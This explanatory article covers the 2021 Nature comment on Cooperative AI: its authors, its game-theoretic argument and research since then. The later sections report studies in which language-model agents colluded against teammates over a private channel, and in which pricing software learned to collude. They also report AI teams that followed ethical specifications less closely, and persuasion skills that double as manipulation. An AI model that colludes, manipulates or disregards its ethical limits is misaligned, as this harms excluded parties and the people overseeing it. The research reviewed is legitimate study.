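# "Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground": the 2021 Nature comment, its argument and its consequences

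## What the comment argued, who wrote it and where it came from

"Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground" is a comment article in the journal *Nature*, published online on 4 May 2021 and in print in volume 593, pages 33 to 36. Its six authors argued that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers had mostly studied machines acting alone, and that the field should now treat cooperation as a central problem. Cooperative AI is AI research that aims to help people, machines and organisations find ways to improve their joint welfare. Cooperative intelligence means the skills needed to bring about mutually beneficial joint action. The article also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, to support this research.

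### The authors and the two years before publication

Allan Dafoe studied war before he turned to AI. At Yale he researched peace between great powers, and reputation and honour as motives for fighting, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe*. When the comment was published, he was an associate professor at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and directed GovAI, the institute's centre for the governance of AI. Gillian Hadfield was a professor of law and of strategic management at the University of Toronto, where she also directed an institute for technology and society.

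The other four were computer scientists. Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft. Kate Larson, a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada and a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, studied how self-interested agents interact. Yoram Bachrach, also at DeepMind, worked on game theory and multi-agent systems. Thore Graepel led a research group at DeepMind and held a part-time chair in machine learning at University College London, according to his biography in the AAMAS conference's keynote announcement, *Thore Graepel* (2020). He had earlier contributed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. Three of the six authors therefore had posts at DeepMind.

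The comment grew out of a longer paper by an overlapping group, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues date that paper's first draft to August 2019. On 4 June 2020, a short statement of the same programme began to circulate among possible co-organisers of a workshop, and it went online on 1 September. The workshop took place on 12 December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the paper's public draft is dated 15 December.

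All six of the comment's authors helped to run that workshop. The other three organisers listed on the event's official page, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), were Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Sarit Kraus. Bachrach and Hadfield opened the day, Graepel and Dafoe presented the long paper, Larson chaired the panel and Horvitz closed the event. In one keynote, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon distinguished playing a game well from designing a better one. The accepted papers, listed by the Cooperative AI Foundation (2020), covered bidding in bridge, fair and private voting rules, and the division of tasks between people and machines.

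Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel co-wrote both texts. The long paper's other four authors were Edward Hughes, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee and Joel Leibo, all of DeepMind. Hadfield and Horvitz co-wrote only the comment, but are thanked for their input in the long paper's acknowledgements.

In *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation credits the two papers with launching cooperative AI as a field. That is fair for the name and the organised effort, but the subject is older. Dafoe and colleagues themselves trace research on multi-agent systems back to the 1970s and cite a 1997 paper in which Kraus urged her colleagues to study agents whose interests only partly coincide.

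### Common interest, mixed motives and conflict

In this literature, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings, makes decisions and acts on them, such as a person, a program or a firm. Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts towards those that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way together, so each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others improve. Alignment is the task of making an AI system act as the people it serves intend.

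Dafoe and colleagues sort situations by how far the parties' interests agree, because the difficulty of cooperating depends on it. When interests are purely common, whatever is better for one party is better for all. For example, two friends carrying a heavy box through a doorway can fail by lifting at different moments, but neither gains from the other's failure. In pure conflict, such as chess, one party's gain is always the other's loss. All other situations involve mixed motives, where interests partly agree and partly clash. The buyer and seller of a used car, for instance, both want the sale to go through but disagree about the price.

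Pure conflict makes up a small share of possible games. The simplest games have two players with two options each, which gives four possible outcomes. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways (leaving out ties), so there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Many of these are the same game with the options listed in another order, and removing the duplicates leaves 144 games, the number that Dafoe and colleagues take from the standard classification. One player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's in only 6 of the 144, and the two rankings are identical in another 6. In the remaining 132, the players' interests partly conflict and partly align. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them will usually have something to gain by working together, if only against the third.

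Such a count covers possible games and doesn't measure how often each kind occurs in life. The authors say they believe pure conflict is rare in life too. They complain that nearly all the best-known successes of AI with more than one player have been in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft.

A perfectly aligned assistant is one of the easy cases in this scheme, because its goals match its owner's exactly and the two have a pure common interest. The harder cases arise when the assistant has to deal with someone else's assistant.

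### From the solitary machine to a science of cooperation

The authors wanted to change a habit they called methodological individualism (social scientists use the phrase in another sense). Larson explained it in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with Kate Larson about co-operative AI*. AI researchers usually picture one agent that senses its environment and makes decisions, and they usually assume that nobody else is there. She traced this picture to the 1950s, when it made sense to start with the simplest setting because learning, communicating and deciding were all difficult for a machine. She argued that many of the basic skills now exist, and that the systems that have them will not stay in isolation.

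Hadfield has taken a stronger position. In the abstract of a talk in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, she rejects the idea of building the individual first and adding cooperation afterwards. She argues that humans would not exist without their evolved capacity to cooperate, and that the ability to read a group's rules and help maintain them is at the core of human intelligence. On Larson's account, cooperation is the next problem for research to take up, and the earlier work stands. If Hadfield is right, some of that work may have been wrong to start with the individual.

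Larson illustrates what a solitary design misses with a driver waiting for a parking space. The driver has stopped in a busy street because another car is about to leave its spot, and traffic builds up behind. Pulling over to let the others by would suit nearly everyone, but one of them might take the space. A driver who expects that will stay put and block the street, which leaves everybody worse off than if the others could credibly promise to drive on.

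Consider a self-driving car in the same spot. Better object detection will locate every vehicle behind it more exactly, and that does nothing for the problem, because the car has to convey "pass me, but leave the space", the others have to understand the message, and the car needs some reason to expect that they will respect it. The situation is one of mixed motives: all want the street to clear, and two of them may want the same space. The long paper contains the same scene, told from the side of the drivers behind, and asks whether they can credibly commit to leaving the space alone. (Commitment is one of four capabilities around which that paper organises its programme.)

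Larson called her example a little speculative, since fleets of driverless cars were still a dream when she gave it. But Dafoe and colleagues cite some evidence of the general difficulty, from work on self-driving cars that did well among other automated vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. Human drivers understand that movement as a claim to go first, which a car's software would not detect if it tracked only the change of position.

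The authors then turned to AI systems in general. Assistants and recommendation algorithms already dealt with billions of people but had little understanding of them, according to the University of Waterloo's summary of the argument, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). In the coming years, many more systems would interact with people and with each other, fast and in complicated ways, in road traffic, financial markets, mass communication and security. Systems that handled this badly would fail to deliver what their makers promised and could also seriously damage relationships between people and across society.

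The authors argued that cooperation needs a research programme of its own because cooperative intelligence is "unlikely to emerge as a by-product" of other AI research (quoted in Clark, 2021, *Import AI 248*). The whole case depends on this forecast, since a separate programme might be unnecessary if machines learned to cooperate as they became more capable in general. The long paper supports the forecast indirectly, with a citation study suggesting that machine-learning researchers were giving cooperation little attention in 2020. The study doesn't show what a very capable machine would learn without their help.

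If the forecast is right, the proposed remedy follows fairly directly. The authors called for more work on cooperative games and complex social spaces, on norms and behaviour, and on the tools and infrastructure that help people to cooperate. They also wanted AI researchers to work with people in fields that had studied cooperation for much longer, namely psychologists, lawyers, historians, sociologists, anthropologists, political scientists and economists.

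Larson acknowledged in the Waterloo interview that bringing these disciplines together is itself a problem of cooperation. She added that the word "cooperation" is vague, and that somebody has to make it specific enough to allow progress. AI researchers like to measure progress on small games, and she expected it to be very hard to find games rich enough to be worth solving and to tell whether a system had improved.

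### Three kinds of cooperation

The comment's programme covers cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and between people who use AI as a tool. A summary by Rohin Shah, a researcher who edited the weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, is a good short guide because it gives an example of each.

The comment's examples of cooperation between AIs are two tabletop games, Hanabi and Diplomacy. In Hanabi, a card game, players see every hand except their own, share a single score and have a limited number of hints to tell each other what to play. Nobody has a reason to lie, so the challenge is to give hints that a partner will interpret correctly. In Diplomacy, a board game, seven players command the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their written orders simultaneously, and they are free to break their promises. Players need allies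 to succeed, but those who trust every ally usually lose. Because Hanabi is a game of pure common interest, a machine could become excellent at it without learning when to doubt a partner, a skill it would need for the mixed motives of Diplomacy. Bachrach and his colleagues published a method for learning to play a version of Diplomacy without negotiation in 2020, and a study of negotiation and honesty in the game in 2022.

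The central example of cooperation between AI and people is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing at the start what the person wants. The machine has to learn this from what the person does, and the person may learn to give clearer signals. This is close to alignment when there is only one person, but a machine helping several people also has to understand norms and institutions, because the people want different things and already have ways of settling those differences.

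Machine translation illustrates the third kind. Two people who share no language can trade or work together once a program translates for them. The program need not be an agent, and it has no partner whose intentions it must work out. Larson counted translation as Cooperative AI because it supports cooperation between humans. The drawback of this breadth is that a translation program and a Diplomacy player share a purpose but few techniques.

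The three kinds can also blend into one another. Dafoe and colleagues describe pairs of people who each have an AI assistant. At first the people cooperate and the machines help. As the machines improve, they handle more of the interaction themselves, as two fully self-driving cars would without their passengers interacting at all. The problem is then mainly between the machines, but the people's interests are still at stake.

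### First notices

Most of the early attention came from people close to the authors. Demis Hassabis (2021), the head of DeepMind, praised the comment on social media on 5 May and endorsed its call for interdisciplinary research. He described the goal as more helpful collaboration between AI systems and their human users, which is only one of the three kinds of cooperation the comment covers. Larson's university published its announcement the next day.

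Jack Clark covered the comment in his newsletter on 10 May. He observed that most AI research builds systems that people delegate tasks to rather than actively cooperate with. He expected a change of approach to produce smarter systems and help people learn from what those systems do.

The *Alignment Newsletter* put the comment first among its highlights. In the newsletter, Rohin Shah agreed that success in cooperative AI would make the world better in expectation, but he was less sure that the authors had picked the best technical route to it. Shah worked at DeepMind too and had spoken at the 2020 workshop, though he noted that the views in the newsletter were his own.

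## Why the authors held that cooperation needs its own research

The four-page comment has little room for argument, but Dafoe and colleagues make the full case for a separate field in their long 2020 paper. They argue that AI researchers had neglected cooperation, that this neglect would be harder to correct later, and that success in alignment would not make up for it. They then set out four capabilities for the field to work on.

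### Why pure conflict drew so much attention

The argument that researchers have neglected cooperation starts from a count of simple two-player games. When each player has two options, only 6 of the 144 games, or one in 24, are pure conflict. The share shrinks fast as games grow, because a game is pure conflict only if the second player ranks the outcomes in exactly the reverse order of the first. With three options each, there are nine outcomes and 362,880 ways to rank them, so only one game in 362,880 is pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues add that players with opposite rankings can still share an interest. If one player cares a great deal about the result and the other hardly at all, a payment from the first to the second can leave both better off.

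In *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*, Bárány, Lee and Shubik also observe that pure conflict soon becomes a negligible share of all games, but they warn that a tiny class of games can still matter a great deal because human affairs often have a special structure. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous problem of cooperation, is just one of the 144 games, so it is rarer than pure conflict. Some shared interest doesn't always mean that there is a problem to solve, either. In 36 of the 144 games, both players have the same favourite outcome and will usually reach it without help.

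Pure conflict is rare, but it produced many of AI's famous results, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest this is because it is easier to solve. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing course alone. When two players' gains and losses cancel exactly, a program can search for the strategy that guarantees the best minimum result however the opponent plays. If both players use such a strategy, they are in equilibrium, and standard methods compute it efficiently. If there are several equilibria, each player can pick a strategy from any of them without consulting the other.

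That last convenience disappears when the players need to cooperate. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road will pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, but the drivers will crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

To see whether the famous results reflected a wider pattern, the authors studied citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into work on pure conflict, mixed motives and common interest, then measured how often papers in different fields cited each group. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work were to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

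The authors call the keywords a rough proxy. A keyword can't separate a paper about chess from one that uses chess to test a general learning method. Researchers also often cite a paper for its method, so someone who cites AlphaGo may be interested in its neural networks rather than Go. Even at 15%, pure conflict received a minority of the citations. The figures therefore support the modest claim that machine-learning researchers leaned towards conflict more than researchers in neighbouring fields did.

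Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the work on conflict was useful. Research on poker produced counterfactual regret minimisation, which others later used to improve results in games of mixed motives. They also saw the field already turning towards games of pure common interest, such as Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. But they worried that these games don't raise the problems of trust and commitment, which arise only when motives are mixed.

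One of them, Joel Leibo, has since restated the complaint with other colleagues in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026). They write that insights about cooperation remain peripheral to the main work of training ever larger models. This is their judgement of the field, and they did not repeat the citation study. They call a design "solipsistic" if it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback, when in fact people, institutions and other AI systems react to whatever a developer releases.

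### Habits that are hard to change later

Dafoe and colleagues argue for starting early because conventions are hard to change once adopted. People keep to a convention because they expect others to. Once a whole country drives on the left, a driver who switches alone will cause an accident, even if everyone would have been better off on the right. They argue that much cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms, precedents and protocols that persist in the same way. Developers who release AI systems without thinking about cooperation could lock in poor ones by accident. The authors therefore wanted systems to be "forward compatible" with later advances, meaning that better ways of cooperating could still be added to them.

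Trivedi and colleagues explain how a bad arrangement might take hold. Most coordination problems have several stable outcomes, and small details such as the timing or scale of a release may decide which one a society reaches. Network effects, infrastructure and habit can then make that outcome hard or impossible to leave. AI developers can also change a system in days, while organisations may need months to respond and laws may need years. This reasoning draws on general models of tipping points. It makes lock-in plausible for AI but does not show how likely it is.

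One weakness in the argument is that a standard engineers adopt before they understand the problem could itself become a bad convention. Dafoe and his co-authors say only that earlier research is better if all else is equal, which supports early study more strongly than early standards.

They also had a practical reason for choosing 2020. Multi-agent research had progressed slowly in some areas, partly because a system open to many kinds of agent needs agents that can learn and adapt to one another. Recent advances in machine learning had made such agents easier to build.

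### Why aligned assistants are not enough

Dafoe and colleagues separate cooperation from alignment by asking whose interests count. Coordination between an assistant and its owner is vertical, because the owner's wishes take priority and the machine should serve them. Coordination is horizontal when it involves several people or organisations whose interests all count. The authors treat alignment as mainly a vertical problem and the core of Cooperative AI as a horizontal one. They take the parties' basic preferences as given and ask how the parties can do better together. In their view, alignment researchers gave too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

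*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example of how perfect vertical coordination can still end badly. Two self-driving cars can each take a motorway, worth 6 to a car, or a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway, and by 2 if both take the beach road.

Suppose these numbers are exactly what the passengers care about, so both cars are perfectly aligned. If the other car takes the motorway, a passenger gets 3 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road. If the other car takes the beach road, the passenger gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the beach road. The motorway is better in both cases, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. But if the passengers make the trip every day, they could take turns, and each would get 6 one day and 2 the next, an average of 4 instead of 3. Making the cars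 more faithful to their passengers would not achieve this, because each car already makes the best choice for its own passenger.

The example also shows the limits of cooperation. Each passenger would like 6 every day, but no agreement can put both of them alone on the motorway. Better cooperation can raise the average from 3 to at most 4. Sourbut and colleagues accordingly distinguish failures caused by agents' weak planning and communication from failures caused by their incompatible goals.

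They also prove that there are games with a single equilibrium in which the people do arbitrarily badly compared with the best available outcome, even though every machine is fully capable and serves its owner perfectly. The proof does not establish how often real assistants will face such games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws the same lesson for AI safety, but adds that agents that faithfully represent people can do less to improve matters when those people are deeply at odds.

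Experiments on AI teams support the same conclusion, though less directly. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a software company. The teams met business goals better but followed their ethical specifications less closely. Agents working on a narrow part of the job overlooked the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. However, the agents in each team worked for one organisation rather than for rival owners, so the study only partly tests horizontal coordination. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also notes that none of the studies it reviews on this question established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start.

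Dafoe and colleagues answer the objection that multi-agent research already covers cooperation by describing a research field as a bet about which conversations will be productive. They thought that AI researchers, economists, biologists and political scientists were working on the same problem without a common goal or vocabulary, and that a named field would bring them together. The bet is reasonable, but game theory can't show whether it will succeed. That depends on whether the conversations produce results that the older fields would have missed.

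### Understanding and communication

The authors introduce their four capabilities with small games, choosing each new game so that the previous solution no longer works. The first game requires only understanding, the ability to take account of what others want, believe and are likely to do.

Two researchers are each choosing a problem to work on. One prefers the first problem whatever her colleague does. He is happy with either, as long as they work together. Their interests don't conflict, so he only needs to know her preference to join her, and both will then score 1. If he doesn't know it, he may choose the second problem, which leaves him with 0 and her with 0.5.

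It can be hard to learn what people want. They may not know all their preferences or be able to state them, and when interests conflict they may have reasons to misstate them. Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish maintaining cooperation from starting it, which takes a deeper kind of understanding. Partners who already cooperate can learn from experience that it benefits them, but those who have never tried must imagine an arrangement that neither has seen.

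In the Stag Hunt, both players know everything about the payoffs and can still fail. Two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the hunter choosing the row:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. (18 of the 144 simple games have two equilibria, according to *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning for large language models.) Both hunters prefer the stag, which brings each of them 1 if they hunt it together, but a hunter who goes after it alone loses 1.2. Hunting hare always brings 0. If *p* is the chance that the other hunter joins in, hunting stag brings *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) on average, which is 2.2*p* − 1.2. The stag is worth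 hunting only if *p* is greater than 6/11, or about 55%, so a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either should settle for the hare. Dafoe and colleagues give the payoffs, and the threshold is calculated from them.

A message can raise that chance. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best reply is to hunt stag, which gives the first hunter a reason to do as promised. Neither hunter has a motive to lie, because a hunter who plans to catch a hare gets 0 whatever the other does. If the hare hunter gained from sending the other after the stag, the message would be less trustworthy.

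Real messages need shared meanings and have to arrive in time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow could take more than 12 hours to process, and the two governments installed a hotline afterwards. For machines, the difficulty is often shared meaning. Researchers have trained agents to invent their own signals and solve tasks with them, but Dafoe and colleagues report that the resulting languages usually lack basic features of human language, so people would struggle to communicate with the agents.

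Conflicting interests make communication even harder, because each side may gain by deceiving the other. One remedy is a costly signal, an action that is too hard to fake. The standard example is a good grade in a demanding course, which gives an employer better evidence than the student's own assurances. Another remedy is cryptography, which can let hospitals contribute to a medical study without handing over patients' records.

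### Commitment and institutions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even honest and perfectly informed players fail. Imagine two traders who exchange goods by post. Each can send the goods as agreed or send an empty box:

| | Other sends goods | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Sends goods** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Cheats** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A trader gains an extra 0.5 by cheating, whatever the other trader does. So both cheat and get 0, although both could have had 1. Talk doesn't help, because a trader who fully believes the other's promise still does better by cheating. A binding promise to send the goods no matter what would also fail, since the other trader could cheat and get 1.5.

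The traders need a conditional commitment. Suppose one trader gives their goods to a third party, who will release them only when the other trader's goods arrive. The other trader now gets a payoff of 1 for sending their goods and 0 for cheating, so they will send them. The third party is a commitment device, which is anything that makes a promise or threat credible by removing options or changing their payoffs.

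A conditional commitment ties a party to behaviour that depends on what others do, which makes it powerful but hard to make. Dafoe and colleagues cite an agreement among US states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. Each state's pledge takes effect only when enough other states have made it too, so no state has to go first. The authors hoped that AI researchers would develop languages for writing such commitments precisely, and saw promise in trusted hardware and in contracts that a computer carries out automatically. Tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car, for instance, could make its report of an accident believable.

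Institutions, the fourth capability, are the rules and expectations that shape what people do. They range from informal habits to governments, and they can solve the traders' problem by changing the game. An authority can remove the temptation to cheat by fining cheaters more than 0.5. Without an authority, repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if the traders care enough about the future.

Suppose they trade indefinitely, each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, and either will cheat for ever once the other has cheated. Cheating gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in every later round. If the fraction is one third, those losses are worth 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 and so on, which adds up to 0.5, the same as the gain. Cooperation therefore holds if the next round counts at least one third as much as this one. The authors state the general result that repetition can sustain cooperation, and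 the one-third threshold is again a calculation from their payoffs.

Permanent retaliation is harsh, since one lost parcel would end the trade for good. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so trade can resume once a cheat cooperates again. Both strategies, however, need trade with no known last round. If the traders know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues observe that players who can't reason so far ahead may keep cooperating for longer. More understanding can therefore make cooperation worse, even though the programme lists understanding as its first capability.

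Designing an institution also requires thinking about the welfare of the whole group, whereas understanding, communication and commitment mostly help one party deal with others. Institutions can grow out of individual behaviour, as they did in file-sharing networks. Users at first refused to share with people who gave nothing back, and the software later enforced the same rule by slowing the service for those who didn't contribute. The authors suggest that people could one day state what they want from an institution and let an AI system design it. But they caution that a voting rule optimised by a machine may be too complicated for voters to understand, and part of the appeal of a simple election is that anyone can check how it works.

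Trivedi and colleagues go further and define cooperation as the process by which a society chooses among its possible stable arrangements. They argue that no system can have this property on its own, and they reject treating it as another capability to scale up or a task to solve. A fixed exam might measure whether a model understands the Stag Hunt or can write a credible promise, but on their view, researchers testing for cooperation also need to place the model among people and other systems that adapt to it, and observe which arrangement the group settles into.

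## Where readers disagreed, and what the evidence since 2021 shows

### Whether better cooperation does good overall

The case for Cooperative AI assumes that people are better off when they and their machines cooperate more skilfully. Dafoe and colleagues questioned this themselves, and their 2020 paper describes three kinds of harm that more skilful cooperation might cause.

Cooperation can hurt those it leaves out. Criminals trade more easily when a darknet market has a good reputation system, and bidders who work together can rig an auction. Customers depend on firms not cooperating over prices, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives an example from Germany. From 2017, many petrol stations there adopted software that adjusts prices in response to past prices, competitors and the weather. Investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Such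 software can learn to collude without being told to, because higher prices bring more profit.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion among language models. They gave teams of AI agents a common task, such as assigning software repairs or transferring hospital patients, and opened a private channel between two of the agents. Nobody told the pair to misuse it, yet most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude against the rest of the team. This may be less alarming than it sounds. Agents often wrote messages planning to collude but then acted harmlessly, and in one private message that the researchers print as an example, the pair merely divide up the work to avoid duplication.

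Many cooperative skills also serve coercion. Knowing what people want reveals where they are vulnerable, and learning to send messages that others believe is useful to a liar. Commitment is the clearest case. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each chooses whether to swerve:

| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
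| **Drives straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the other gets 0.5 for swerving and 0 for driving on, and so swerves. The commitment that made a promise credible in the Prisoner's Dilemma here makes a threat credible.

The threat does prevent a crash. If the drivers can't coordinate, the balanced strategy is for each to swerve half the time. They then crash one time in four and get 0.75 each on average. The locked wheel raises their total from 1.5 to 2, but the driver who made the threat takes 1.5 of that and leaves the other with 0.5, which is less than before. (Dafoe and colleagues give the payoffs, and the averages follow from them.)

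The third difficulty is that cooperation often depends on punishment or rivalry. A contract holds because a court can punish whoever breaks it, and competition between groups has pushed their members to work together. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that rivalry between teams may be a good way to teach AI agents to cooperate, but agents that learn this way may well learn to coerce too.

They nevertheless expect large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do good on balance. They think it plausible that the direct gains to the people who cooperate will often outweigh the losses to outsiders. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard remain evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also point to history, in which large cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than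 small parasitic ones.

Chicken shows how the cancelling can fail. If both drivers lock their steering wheels, they crash and both get 0. Dafoe and colleagues answer that deterrence restrains destructive power, and that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards each other. But deterrence works only if each side learns of the other's threat in time to back down. The cancelling also fails in the petrol station example, where both sellers gain at the motorists' expense. Motorists would need to get better at cooperating too, perhaps by buying as a group, so the hypothesis depends heavily on how widely the gains in cooperative ability are shared. The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because Dafoe and colleagues themselves think that rivalry between groups plausibly drove those transitions. If so, history shows that cooperative groups tend to win, which doesn't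 mean that everyone ends up better off.

The Cooperative AI Foundation responds to these risks with a policy of differential progress, which means advancing skills that mostly help cooperation faster than skills that also serve deception or threats. Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested some candidates for such skills. Plain messages may be fairly safe, since a listener who gains nothing from them can ignore them. Contracts that need everyone's consent may be safer than devices that one party can use alone, because each party can refuse a bad deal. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who expects a payoff of 0.75 without an agreement would sign a contract for both to swerve, which is worth 1, but would refuse a contract worth 0.5. The policy is sensible but hard to apply to a skill like understanding, since a fair bargain and an effective threat both require knowing what the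 other side wants.

### Whether multi-agent reinforcement learning was the right method

In 2021 Rohin Shah considered how the comment's programme might reduce catastrophic risk, and saw three routes. AI systems that can cooperate with any kind of agent should be less prone to conflict, failed bargaining and commitment races, in which each side rushes to make its threat binding first. Systems that cooperate well with people in particular should be easier to align with the person they serve and should get on better with everyone else. Finally, systems that help others cooperate could make it easier to deal with biological risks, nuclear war and climate change. Shah was most hopeful about this last route because it left the most room for improvement, and he regarded the other two as almost special cases of it.

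Shah's doubts were about the method. The comment promoted multi-agent reinforcement learning for cooperation between machines, which he found plausible but not obviously the best approach. He suggested it might be better to take a large language model, already trained on a huge amount of text, and train it further (fine-tune it) to be cooperative, using human judgments.

There is a good argument for each method. In multi-agent training, an agent can run into problems of trust that a person grading its answers might overlook. But agents that learn from scratch start without human language or customs, and they may not learn to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that agents learning independently tend to end up defecting in a dilemma they play only once.

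Shah was right about the starting point. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports that interest has shifted from agents that learn from scratch to language models. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), for example, each agent was a released language model with written instructions, a private copy of its task and five tools, such as ones to read files or run tests. The agents communicated with their teammates through a shared file and sometimes a chat. Their underlying models did not change during the work, so they could learn from each other only by reading what the others wrote.

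It is less clear how the second half of Shah's suggestion has fared. Developers do train language models on human judgments, but Vaid notes that this tends to make models agree with their users. That is vertical coordination, which doesn't teach two assistants to find terms that suit both of their owners. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning had developed ways for agents to reward each other's cooperation or influence how others learn, but according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, nobody had really transferred these methods to language-model agents by early 2025.

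### Whether cooperation comes with general ability

The comment's central forecast was that cooperative intelligence would probably not emerge as a by-product of other AI research. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the question more precise by distinguishing three types of failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but others need them to compete. According to the report, miscoordination is likely to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning, but greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse.

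They also describe seven risk factors for these failures. Agents may have private information or be unable to make commitments that others trust. Small changes can spread through a network, and systems that adapt to each other can set off feedback loops. Competition may favour agents with undesirable traits. A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, and a system of many agents creates new security vulnerabilities.

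One of the report's own experiments shows miscoordination. It paired a language model trained on American driving rules with one trained on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side for an ambulance. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. As evidence of conflict, the report cites a test in which agents shared fish stocks, pastures or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. These models are now old, and better communication should solve problems like the ambulance one.

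The Concordia Contest, held at NeurIPS 2024, tested how well AI agents cooperate. It had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the code around it, which handled tasks such as memory and planning. The agents played characters in five text-based settings. In one, workers could strike for higher wages, but each was tempted to keep working and let the others take the risk. The organisers then moved the agents to new scenarios with unfamiliar partners.

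The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues found that the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. This complicates differential progress, because persuasion can also be used to manipulate. Because every agent used the same small model, we can't tell from the contest whether more capable models cooperate better.

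Tewolde and colleagues compared six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o. Each model's instructions were to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, among them the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about paying for a public good. The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. The results below show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, first with all models equally common and then after a simulated process in which higher-scoring models became more common:

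| Arrangement | Models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners with visible records | 23–32% | not measured |
| A mediator who chooses for those who delegate | 70% | 100% |
| A contract for payments between players | 80% | 100% |

The 7% isn't evidence of a selfish character, because a player with orders to maximise its own points should defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The useful finding is that capable models with such orders often cooperate once an arrangement makes cooperation score better. In most of the games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time without any arrangement, but it scored lowest under mediation, partly because it sometimes chose its moves at random to "stay unpredictable". Newer models were better at identifying when cooperation was in their interest, so some cooperative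 skill seems to come with general ability. The most effective arrangements were ones that players could decline, as Dafoe and colleagues had hoped.

In theory, a full record of past behaviour can support cooperation as well as a contract can. Reputation worked far worse than that with the models, which cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record.

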